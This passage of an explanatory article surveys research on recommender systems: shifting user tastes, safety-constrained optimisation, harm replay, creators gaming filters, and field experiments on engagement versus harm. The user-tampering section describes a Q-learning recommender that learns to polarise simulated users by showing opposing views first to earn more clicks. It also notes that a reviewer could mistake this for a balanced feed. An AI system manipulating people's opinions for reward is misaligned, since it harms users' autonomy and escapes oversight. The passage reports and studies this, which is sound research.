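The result changes once the model includes preference dynamics, the way users' tastes respond to what they see. Chee and colleagues assume that people move towards what they choose. After a user picks item $v$, the new tastes are a weighted average of the user's inherent tastes $u_0$, the item, and the current tastes:

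$$u_{t+1} = \beta u_0 + \alpha v + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, u_t$$

Tastes eventually settle at a point that depends on the policy, so $q$ now depends on the policy too.

An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. A platform can recommend cooking videos or mild dieting videos. Extreme dieting videos are harmful and exist only on other sites. Tastes are represented by a single number, with cooking at −1, mild dieting at 1 and extreme dieting at 2. The user starts at 0.2, a slight leaning towards dieting. The constant $c$ is 2, and the weights are those from Chee and colleagues' experiments ($\beta = 0.15$, with $\alpha = 0.5$ for harmless items and 0.25 for harmful ones).

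| What the feed recommends | Clicks at first | Harmful choices at first | Clicks once tastes settle | Harmful choices once tastes settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild dieting | 38% | 26% | 55% | 30% |
| Cooking | 29% | 30% | 39% | 14% |

At first, the dieting feed is better on both counts, because it keeps the user on the platform. In the long run, it leads to more than twice as many harmful choices as the cooking feed. The platform's violating-view rate is zero in every case.

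Alternating optimisation, an obvious way to account for changing tastes, can miss much better policies. The algorithm finds the best policy for the user's current tastes, calculates where tastes will settle under that policy, and repeats. But it treats tastes as fixed when it chooses each policy, so by the first theorem it maximises clicks. In the example, it picks dieting, the user's tastes move towards dieting, and it picks dieting again. With $\lambda = 100$, it never finds the cooking feed, which scores −13.4, compared with −29.9 for the dieting feed. Chee and colleagues prove that this kind of shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

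Their alternative is to adjust the policy and the settled tastes together. Write $U$ for the objective and $\bar{u}$ for the settled tastes. The effect of a small change in the policy $\pi$ then has two parts:

$$\frac{dU}{d\pi} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial \pi} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial \bar{u}}\,\frac{d\bar{u}}{d\pi}$$

The first term is the immediate effect on clicks and harm, and the second is the effect through tastes, which alternating optimisation leaves out. No formula gives $\bar{u}$ directly, but it has to satisfy an equation of the form $\bar{u} = F(\pi, \bar{u})$, since settled tastes no longer change. Differentiating that equation gives

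$$\frac{d\bar{u}}{d\pi} = \left(I - \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi}$$

and a standard optimiser can do the rest, although it may stop at a policy that isn't the best one.

Chee and colleagues tested the gradient method on five film genres, with 100 films and 100 users in each. A film counted as harmful if a parents' guide rated it severe for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. In science fiction, the gradient method got clicks 81.2% of the time and led to harmful choices 3.7%, compared with 74.2% and 5.5% for alternating optimisation. It also did better on both measures in action, adventure and comedy. In fantasy, the rate of harmful choices was 3.4% with either method, and the gradient method got slightly fewer clicks. The paper reports that the gradient method improved the combined objective by up to 77% over random recommendations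 and up to 39% over alternating optimisation.

These results show that the method solves the model, but they don't show whether real people behave as the model assumes. The films and starting tastes came from real ratings, but the simulated users followed the same equations that the method uses. The recommender also had access to how attractive each harmful film was to each user, even though it never showed those films. A real platform can't see most of what its users watch elsewhere, and its moderators don't label that content.

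Media Bias Detector's *Examining Media Coverage of Misinformation* cites research by Hosseinmardi and Watts, who found that users' own choices drive most consumption of extreme content. It also cites a more recent study in which only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. This is good evidence against the claim that recommenders push such videos on people, but it does not settle whether earlier, harmless recommendations helped to create the demand for them. In Chee and colleagues' model, 0% of recommendations lead to harmful items, and users choose every harmful item themselves.

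### User tampering

In that model, tastes change as a side effect of getting clicks. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning could also learn to change people's opinions because doing so earns more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call this user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*.

The argument starts with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A causal diagram of the system therefore needs a variable for opinions that the recommender cannot observe. What people read can change their opinions, and their opinions affect what they click on next, so the diagram has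 a path from a recommendation, through the user's opinions, to a later reward. If some opinions lead to more clicks than others, an algorithm that maximises long-term clicks can increase its reward by moving people towards those opinions.

The path makes tampering possible, but a particular algorithm may not learn to tamper. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a policy exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect opinions.

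They tested this with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value $Q$ of each action in each state by trial and error. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

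The learned policy worked in three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified the user's political side. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half, it recommended articles from the user's own side. Showing a strong-left user seven right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones loses about 2.1 expected clicks. If those articles raised the chance of a left-wing click from 40% to 75%, the next 15 left-wing articles would bring 5.25 more expected clicks. The policy followed the same pattern with users who were not in its training data, but it did not polarise the centrist, since doing so offered no gain.

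Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect that the algorithm exploited into their experiment, so the results show that a learner can find such an effect but not how strong it is in real people. They based the effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, and they describe their version as greatly simplified.

They also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks. It earned a similar reward without a strategy of polarising people, although about a third of its random choices for a left-wing or right-wing user would have come from the opposing side. So in this simulation, an operator could have avoided deliberate tampering without losing many clicks. But the Q-learning agent converged on tampering every time the researchers retrained it, because an algorithm that maximises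 reward will learn a strategy even if the gain is small.

Evidence on whether feeds change real opinions is mixed. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, contrasts two experiments. Changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months, but a later experiment found that X's algorithmic feed shifted some opinions compared with a chronological one. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) found no significant link between using any of four platforms and a decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. None of this research tested a recommender trained to maximise engagement over many sessions, which would have the strongest incentive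 to tamper with users' preferences.

### Predicting and limiting shifts in taste

Ideally, an operator would know how a new policy will change what people want before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning this from old logs. A neural network trained to predict users' next choices estimates a user's current tastes from what the system offered and what the user chose. The operator can then test a new policy by having it make recommendations to simulated users, whose choices and changes in taste come from the network.

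The operator then has to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a good change. They pick two reference points that seem fairly safe, the user's initial tastes and the tastes the user would develop with random recommendations, and penalise policies whose recommendations would appeal little to someone with those tastes. If $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$, the policy maximises

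$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big(x_t \cdot u_t + \nu_1\, x_t \cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}\Big)\right]$$

The first term is ordinary engagement, given the tastes that the policy itself has produced. The others measure how much the same items would have appealed to the user at the start, and to the same user after a period of random recommendations. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight:

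| Policy | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice, with the extra terms | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the extra terms, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but it recommended items that would have barely appealed to the same users at the start. With the terms, the recommended items would have appealed to them, but engagement was 30% lower. The policy that maximised only the next choice also changed people's tastes, though less, so avoiding reinforcement learning does not remove the problem.

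Carroll and colleagues simulated the users and designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by manipulating them. Users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, which made them easier to engage. The 30% is therefore not an estimate of what a real platform would lose.

These figures also come from tests in which the researchers knew exactly how tastes changed. When they trained the policies on the network's simulated users, the network still ranked the policies correctly, but it overestimated the worse one. It estimated a total of 7.17 on the three measures for the policy without the extra terms, when the true total was 3.36. For the policy with the extra terms, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. Such estimates are good enough for choosing between two policies, but they would be much less reliable for enforcing a limit, because the policy most likely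 to break the limit is the one the network overestimates.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes two limits on how far a system may shift a person's tastes relative to a baseline policy, one for the total shift over a period and one for the shift in a single step. In a constrained Markov decision process, the limit on the total shift would be another constraint alongside the safety constraint. The operator still has to choose the baseline. A teenager's initial tastes are a poor baseline over several years, and a random feed may itself change people in ways nobody would want.

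### What moderators can and cannot see

A moderator label describes a single video, so two policies that show the same videos equally often have the same safety cost, even if one shows them in an order that polarises people. Every article in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation could be accurate and within the rules. More labels, or more accurate ones, would not help, because the harm is not a property of any single article.

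Labels on whole sessions capture more. If the state includes the recent history, a method such as Chirra and colleagues' can use these labels to learn a cost for repetition, such as a long run of dieting videos.

Tampering would be much harder to recognise. A reviewer who saw a left-wing user receive a run of right-wing articles and then left-wing ones might well praise the feed for its balance. The session does not show what the user believed beforehand or would have come to believe with a different feed. Slow changes also happen over hundreds of sessions, and no reviewer watches all of them.

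An operator could test whether its recommendations change what people want by randomly assigning some users to a cautious reference feed for several months. All users would then briefly get the same menu of videos, and the operator would compare the two groups' choices. Moderators could judge whether any difference was harmful, such as one group choosing more videos about extreme dieting. They would be judging the effect of the recommendation policy, which labels on individual videos don't measure.

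The menu has to be the same for both groups because engagement on their own feeds can mislead. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a randomised experiment on a short-video platform that wanted people to go to bed earlier. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest, all of which a moderator would have approved. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and that it showed more of that kind of content after the reminders revealed this. On this account, the feed had changed to fit tastes that people already had.

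### Harm that comes late and then returns

Some harm becomes visible only long after the recommendation that caused it, for example when a false rumour leads to harassment weeks later. If the system records the safety cost when the harm appears, discounting nearly cancels it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost that arrives 50 steps late counts for about 0.5% of its full value. The system therefore has to trace the harm back to the recommendation and assign the cost to that step.

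Even then, a penalty may fade before the same situation comes up again, the "replay" problem mentioned earlier. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* tests for this in a simulated network of users. An item spreads from person to person for 500 steps, and harm registers 50 steps after the item reaches a sensitive group. After a 200-step pause, the test resets what the recommender can observe, keeps its policy fixed, and releases the same item again. If the second outbreak peaks as high as the first, the replay ratio is 1.

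The paper's remedy is to give the platform a lasting memory. For each region of the network, the platform keeps a trace $G$ of recent harm, which fades, and a scar $H$, which grows when the trace is high and doesn't fade. It then makes items less likely to spread into regions with a record of harm:

$$P(x' \mid x, a) \;\propto\; P_0(x' \mid x, a)\; e^{-w_G G(x') - w_H H(x')}$$

Here $P_0$ is the normal probability of moving from state $x$ to state $x'$ after action $a$. With the paper's setting of $w_H = 2$, a scar of 1 cuts a region's weight to 0.135. If the region normally has a 50% chance of being next, and no other region has a record of harm, its chance falls to 12%.

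| Version | Replay ratio | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward only | 1.08 | 100% |
| Policy can see the memory, but spread is unchanged | 0.98 | 96% |
| Shield that blocks risky actions | 0.78 | 82% |
| Memory redirects spread | 0.33 | 82% |
| The same, with redirection off during the replay | 0.91 | 82% |

The last row is good evidence that redirection caused most of the improvement, rather than some change in the policy. The shield is a fair comparison because its threshold gave it the same reward.

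The paper also presents an impossibility theorem. If the policy is fixed, its memory is reset, and the environment responds to each action as it did before, then the second outbreak has the same probability distribution as the first, so the two can differ only by chance. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, because both runs start in the same state, the policy chooses actions with the same probabilities, and the same actions have the same effects.

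The theorem doesn't cover the version in the second row, whose policy could see the lasting record of harm and could have acted more cautiously the second time. In experiments it didn't become more cautious, perhaps partly because it could only choose among three actions, releasing an item aggressively, moderately or conservatively.

Real platforms seldom meet the theorem's conditions. Once a moderator removes a video, the platform cannot recommend it again. Platforms also retrain their recommenders, and in Luo and colleagues' experiment a one-week campaign changed what people saw for weeks. The theorem is more relevant when a platform fails to recognise a new copy of a removed video, or when a borderline video stays up and receives only a temporary penalty. A lasting record would help in those cases.

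But that record applies to groups of people or topics as well as to the items that caused harm. If the platform blames the wrong group, everything that group posts or receives may spread less from then on. The paper acknowledges this risk and the possibility of censorship, and suggests scars that slowly fade. In a test, fading scars gave a replay ratio of 0.38. The simulation counts any spread into the sensitive group as harmful, so it doesn't measure how much harmless content the group would lose.

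### Creators learn what the ranking rewards

A recommender trained on a fixed catalogue learns which videos to pick from it, but on a real platform people make new videos every day and notice which earlier ones did well. Clementson argues that creators learn from ranking which content spreads, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. A feed could therefore do harm by changing what creators make, even if it never changed any viewer's beliefs.

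This is an argument rather than a measurement, but other work supports parts of it. According to *From Likes to Trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026), users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn positive feedback even when they are inaccurate. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research in which some creators believed that algorithms favour provocative content and changed what they made as a result. Creators may act on this belief even if it is wrong. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) therefore treats users, creators and the recommender as a single system in which each responds to the others.

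Moderation adds another incentive. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, analyse a creator who wants to post $x$ but can gain attention by moving the post in the direction of a harmful trend $e$. If the final post $z$ gets past the filter, the creator's payoff is

$$z \cdot e - k\,\lVert z - x \rVert^2$$

where $k$ is the cost of departing from the original idea. If the filter removes the post, the creator loses the first term. Without a filter, the best choice is $z = x + e/(2k)$. When the filter would remove that version but allow the original, the creator does best by posting the nearest version on the boundary of what the filter allows.

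Suppose posts have a severity from 0 to 1, the filter removes anything above 0.6, and $e = 1$. Two creators with $k = 1$ have original ideas at 0.3 and 0.2. They would like to post at 0.8 and 0.7, but both settle for 0.6. Creators who would have posted at different levels above the limit all end up at the limit. Ahmadi and colleagues see this as a benefit, since both posts would have been more extreme without the filter, and they recommend placing the boundary where many posts will gather near it. The same result is a problem for an operator worried about borderline content, because it produces a large number of borderline posts.

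In the two-video feed from earlier, borderline videos (the car-crash compilations) have a 2% chance of breaking the rules, so a cost limit of 0.1% keeps them to 2.56% of views. Suppose their makers learn to stop just short of breaking the rules, which lowers the chance of a violation to 0.1%. A feed of only car-crash compilations would then meet the limit. It would also average 45 seconds of watch time per view instead of 30.4, so a policy that maximises watch time would choose it. A separate limit on borderline content, based on graded labels, would prevent this.

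Stricter moderation can also drive away creators whose work is harmless. In the model in *Spiral of Silence* (2025), removing toxic posts always leaves fewer of them on the platform, but it can also discourage people who post nothing toxic when political hostility is high and creators strongly dislike negative reactions. The recommender then has fewer harmless posts to show in place of harmful ones.

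An ordinary A/B test would miss most of these effects. If 1% of users get a new policy, creators still reach 99% of their audience through the old one and have little reason to change what they make. The test therefore measures how people respond to the kinds of videos creators already make. Creators start to adapt after the full launch, when no users remain on the old policy for comparison.

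## How much engagement does avoiding harm cost?

At any cost limit, the best permitted policy earns a certain amount of engagement. The trade-off curve gives that amount for each limit $d$:

$$R(d) = \max_{\pi}\,\big\{\,J_r(\pi) \;:\; J_c(\pi) \le d\,\big\}$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are a policy's expected reward and safety cost. The curve never falls as the limit loosens, because a looser limit permits every policy that a stricter one does. It also never gets steeper, because an operator can mix two policies and get the average of their results.

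### The slope of the curve

The cost of avoiding a little more harm is the slope of the curve at the current limit, and that slope is the Lagrange multiplier. When there is no duality gap, as in Paternain and colleagues' theorem, the right multiplier $\lambda^*$ for a limit $d$ satisfies the following for every policy:

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big) \le R(d)$$

Now take the best policy under some other limit $d'$. It earns $R(d')$ and its cost is at most $d'$, so

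$$R(d') \le R(d) + \lambda^*\,(d' - d)$$

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope $\lambda^*$ that meets the curve at $d$ and never passes below it. If the curve is smooth at $d$, this line is its tangent there.

In the two-video feed (30 seconds at a 0.05% risk, or 45 seconds at 2%), the curve is a straight line with a slope of 769 seconds per violating view. Adding a third kind of video, with 36 seconds of watch time and a 0.35% risk, changes the slope to 2,000 seconds up to a limit of 0.35% and 545 seconds beyond it. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.9% then reduces watch time by about half a second per view, while tightening it from 0.3% to 0.2% reduces it by two seconds, so a platform that loses little watch time with its first reduction in harm may lose more with the next.

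Most of the lost watch time comes from avoiding harmless videos. When the operator of the original two-video feed tightens the limit from 0.1% to 0.05%, the feed loses all its borderline videos and 1.3% of its watch time, although 98% of those videos broke no rule. If moderators had reviewed every borderline video without error, the feed could show only the cleared ones and average 45 seconds with no violations. The curve therefore rises when the platform has better labels for its videos.

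### Feeds below the curve

A feed can also be below its curve, with less engagement than it could have at the same level of harm. Suppose 5% of a feed's views go to clickbait that holds people for 25 seconds and breaks the rules 1% of the time, and the rest go to ordinary videos. The feed averages 29.75 seconds per view, and 0.0975% of its views go to videos that break the rules. Replacing the clickbait with ordinary videos improves both figures, to 30 seconds and 0.05%. The Kuaishou method raised watch time and reduced rejections on the KuaiRand logs, and Chee and colleagues' method did better on both clicks and harm in four film genres out of five. Both methods started from baselines that were below their curves.

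A platform can give up a lot of engagement and get more harm in return, as seems to have happened with chronological feeds. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects public evidence and the experience of staff from seven large platforms. In experiments in 2020, largely chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, while the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20% respectively. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day, and the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher. The ranked feeds in these comparisons already included quality filters, so the results don't show that engagement ranking is safe by itself.

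An experiment that compares an old feed with a new one measures how much they differ in engagement and harm. The difference in engagement is the loss required to reduce harm only if both feeds get the most engagement possible at their level of harm.

### Engagement, retention and what people say they value

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish engagement, retention and survey responses, which people often lump together. Engagement is what a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking or watching. Retention is whether the user keeps using the platform, which companies track through daily or monthly active users. Survey responses are what users say when asked about one item or the platform as a whole.

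Short-term engagement and retention can move in opposite directions. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in its ranking formula. Removing the terms against clickbait and pages built to carry adverts had the biggest effect. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months, it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group.

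A small effect on departures can cause such a reversal. Suppose removing a filter makes each active user view 0.4% more, but also makes an extra 0.1% of users leave every month. A one-month test would show a 0.3% gain in total viewing. The two effects cancel out after four months, and after two years total viewing is 2% lower than it would have been with the filter. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing, so they would remove the filter.

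Short tests can also underestimate how much a change reduces engagement. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

The reward used in training has the same limitation. If the reward is watch time within a session, it doesn't count whether users return months later. Showing less clickbait therefore lowers the reward when it shortens sessions, even if the company would gain from it.

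A ranking that increases engagement may not show people what they say they value. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (the usual unit for comparing effects on different scales), and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users valued the ranked tweets only slightly more, by 0.06, and valued the political ones among them less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

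More recent research on X suggests the same thing. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes a study in which posts from accounts people followed reflected their stated values, but the values in posts the algorithm tended to amplify correlated negatively with those stated values.

Ranking by stated value might not reduce harm, though. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less hostile than the platform's feed, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. An operator who wants fewer attacks on the other side needs a limit separate from users' preferences.

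Surveys are also hard to use at scale. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated only about 0.2 with the real answers. Even so, when Facebook added predicted answers to "is this worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

### Experiments on real feeds

Several research teams have changed people's feeds and measured the effect on engagement. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users. One of the researchers describes toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile in a 2025 ProMarket article, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*.

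In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to score political posts on X for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four of the signs made up about a tenth of the average feed. For one group of users, a browser extension moved these posts far down the page, which cut exposure to them by 91%.

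*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking methods. Two promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts with ones that the researchers expected to appeal across party lines or to challenge stereotypes. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

William Brady's team compared three feeds on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build them. One maximised predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports the results.

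| Experiment | Platforms | Users | Length of treatment | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Facebook, Twitter, YouTube | 742 | 6 weeks | Less time spent, fewer adverts seen |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 1,256 | 7 days | No significant change at first; a small drop in the final version |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 |
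| Northwestern University | Bluesky | 2,000 | 8 weeks | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |

The experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues is the clearest evidence that people spend less time on a feed with less hostility. A separate survey experiment suggested that this is because toxic posts make people curious. Users who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it, which benefits others, but a user's own engagement doesn't measure that benefit.

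Piccardi and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. In the first version of the paper, users with less hostile feeds liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and made slightly fewer visits, but all the differences could have been due to chance. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the final version, published in *Science*, found that these users spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with what they saw. Because the effect on the like rate appears to have changed direction between versions, the experiment is better evidence for a small loss of time than for any claim about how people respond to each post.

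They also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, which may help explain the loss. Replacing a hostile political post with a civil political one may therefore lose less engagement than replacing it with a nonpolitical one.

Stray and colleagues found that time on X rose under four of the five methods and fell under the fifth, which replaced political posts with ones meant to appeal to both parties. The researchers conclude that platforms may be able to help society without hurting business, which suggests that X's feed may have been below its trade-off curve. The increase was small, about 19 seconds a day. For comparison, participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study had X open for an average of nearly 44 minutes.

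Across the five methods, participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The method closest to moderation, which demoted insults and outrage, caused no significant drop in reported experience and reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.042 standard deviations.

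The Bluesky experiment can't show how much engagement a large platform would lose by changing a ranking that works, because its engagement feed didn't make people post, like or share significantly more than the other two feeds did. Posting and liking also aren't the same as time spent, which matters more to a company that sells adverts. The engagement feed did increase moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the 2024 US election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. After the election, users of the less toxic feed enjoyed the platform more than users of the engagement feed did, which looks like the most encouraging result for safety.

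Experiments with browser extensions also have limits. Stray and colleagues could rearrange only the 30 to 50 items that a platform had already sent, along with some replacements, and only on desktop computers. A platform could choose replacements from everything it hosts, so it should be able to reduce the same content while losing less engagement. However, these experiments, like ordinary A/B tests, don't capture any response from creators.

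A fall in harm can also come simply from people using the platform less. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment in India, separates the two by writing the number of toxic posts a user shares as a product:

$$\text{toxic shares} = N \times \frac{S}{N} \times s^{t}$$

where $N$ is the number of posts viewed, $S$ the number shared, and $s^t$ the proportion of shares that are toxic. The drop in posts viewed contributed more to the result than the drop in the proportion. To see the difference, suppose views fall by 20% and the toxic proportion by 5%, with the sharing rate unchanged. Toxic shares fall by 24%, but most of that is lost business and very little is better behaviour.

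### The price depends on the content

All four experiments in the table reduced divisive or hostile posts, most of which platforms allow. None measured how much engagement a platform loses by showing less content that breaks its rules, the content that a limit based on moderator labels would control.

Removing violating videos should itself reduce watch time very little. If 0.1% of views are of violating videos, and each lasts 15 seconds longer than a view of its replacement would, removing them all reduces watch time by an average of 0.015 seconds per view, or about 0.05%. The larger loss comes from harmless videos that a cautious cost model also excludes. That loss depends on the platform's classifiers and reviewers, so experiments on hostile political posts can't estimate it.

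Avoiding borderline content may sacrifice the most engagement per view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 post by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. YouTube has reduced recommendations of such content, but that decision doesn't show how much engagement it lost.

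Platforms probably lose the least engagement by reducing clickbait, because it disappoints the people who click on it. The reversals at Facebook and YouTube both involved roughly this kind of content, and neither is evidence that a platform would gain users by removing, for example, hateful posts that their audience enjoys.

### A recommender that discourages long sessions

Harm can also come from how much time people spend watching, whatever the content. Limiting this harm conflicts directly with engagement, since the platform earns its reward from the same minutes. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict with simulated users in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*.

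Each user combines two ways of valuing an action:

$$Q(s,a) = \beta\, Q_{\text{plan}}(s,a) + (1-\beta)\, Q_{\text{habit}}(s,a)$$

The first value comes from planning ahead and the second from habit, so a user with a low $\beta$ is more impulsive. A short visit to the platform has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which can have bad aftereffects. Users can also choose healthy activities elsewhere.

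The recommender has two modules. One gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one when use becomes prolonged. Livella and colleagues compared this design with a recommender whose two modules both maximised engagement, in 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

With the engagement-maximising version, users who found most content addictive mainly ended up overusing the platform, while those who found most of it non-addictive gradually left. Adding the restraining module made use more balanced at first, but over time many users left. The results improved when the engagement module learned more slowly, and improved further when each module also learned from the other's feedback. Livella and colleagues report that this last change substantially reduced addictive behaviour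 in every group without a loss of engagement.

Simulated users can help reveal how a design might fail. The researchers can run the same simulated user through several recommenders, which is impossible with a real person. Here they found that a separately trained restraint can drive users away, a problem an operator could check for before a live test. *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, a related simulation paper from 2025, examines whether the signals available to a recommender can predict overuse. Any such restraint would need to predict overuse early enough to act on it.

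Like the simulations described earlier, this one depends on its designers' assumptions about users, so it can't estimate how much engagement a real platform would lose by avoiding harm. If real people rarely connect a bad night's sleep with the app that kept them awake, they will be less likely than the simulated users to leave an engagement-maximising feed, and the platform will lose more engagement by avoiding harm.

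### Does safety pay for itself?

One view is that reducing harm eventually wins back any engagement it loses, because people stay longer on a platform they don't regret using. The Facebook and YouTube reversals are the best evidence for this. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop generally believed that many kinds of quality measure raise long-term retention. If they are right, a company that tests changes for only two weeks is harming itself as well as its users, and better measurement would be enough to change its behaviour.

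The other view is that safety permanently reduces engagement, and that a company will accept the loss only if someone forces it to. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found a drop in engagement over six weeks. Stray and colleagues found one on Facebook in an experiment that ran for months, which they considered long enough for users to adjust. Many of the workshop's participants also reported that quality and engagement are negatively related, and described the problem as large.

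The two views can both be correct about different parts of the curve. Suppose the reward is engagement over several years, including the effect of people leaving. As the operator loosens the limit, the curve rises until it reaches the level of harm $d_0$ that a purely self-interested company would choose, and then stays flat. A company with more harm than $d_0$ gains by reducing it. Below $d_0$, every further reduction costs something, though the first ones may cost very little. If the curve is smooth and roughly quadratic near its peak,

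$$R(d) \approx R(d_0) - \tfrac{k}{2}\,(d_0 - d)^2$$

then cutting harm by 10% costs only a hundredth as much as eliminating it would. Self-interest can therefore justify removing some harm, but it cannot justify a limit below $d_0$.

The value of $d_0$ probably depends on who is harmed. Users who click on a misleading headline are harmed themselves and may leave. Someone who enjoys watching a stranger being harassed has no such reason to leave, and the stranger may not even use the platform. Retaining users therefore gives companies little reason to limit this second kind of harm, although advertisers and regulators may give them other reasons.

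The available evidence leans towards a modest, lasting loss of engagement from reducing hostile content and a long-term gain from removing clickbait. The long-term results came from the companies or from leaked documents, without margins of error, and the independent experiments were too short or too small to measure retention well. If 60% of users are still active after a year, researchers would need about 420,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 percentage points. The total would be roughly 90 times the number of people Stray and colleagues had.

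A decisive test would randomly assign users to several harm limits for at least two years. Moderators would audit a random sample of views in every group to measure how much each kind of harm had fallen. If retention rose with each stricter limit, reducing harm would cause no lasting loss of engagement over the range tested. If the groups with stricter limits were still less active after two years, the gap would measure the lasting loss. To include creators' responses, the platform would have to change the limit for whole countries or languages at a time, which would leave far fewer units to compare. Only the platforms could run a test on this scale, and Facebook has already kept users on different quality settings for two years in an experiment.

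## Do platforms work this way, and who sets the limit?

Large platforms do use human judgements in ranking, but their public descriptions show filters and penalties more often than constraints:

| Platform | What the feed does with unwanted content | Kind of control | Reinforcement learning in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Recommends borderline videos less often | Penalty | None |
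| TikTok | Keeps some kinds of video out of the main feed and breaks up repetitive runs | Filter | None |
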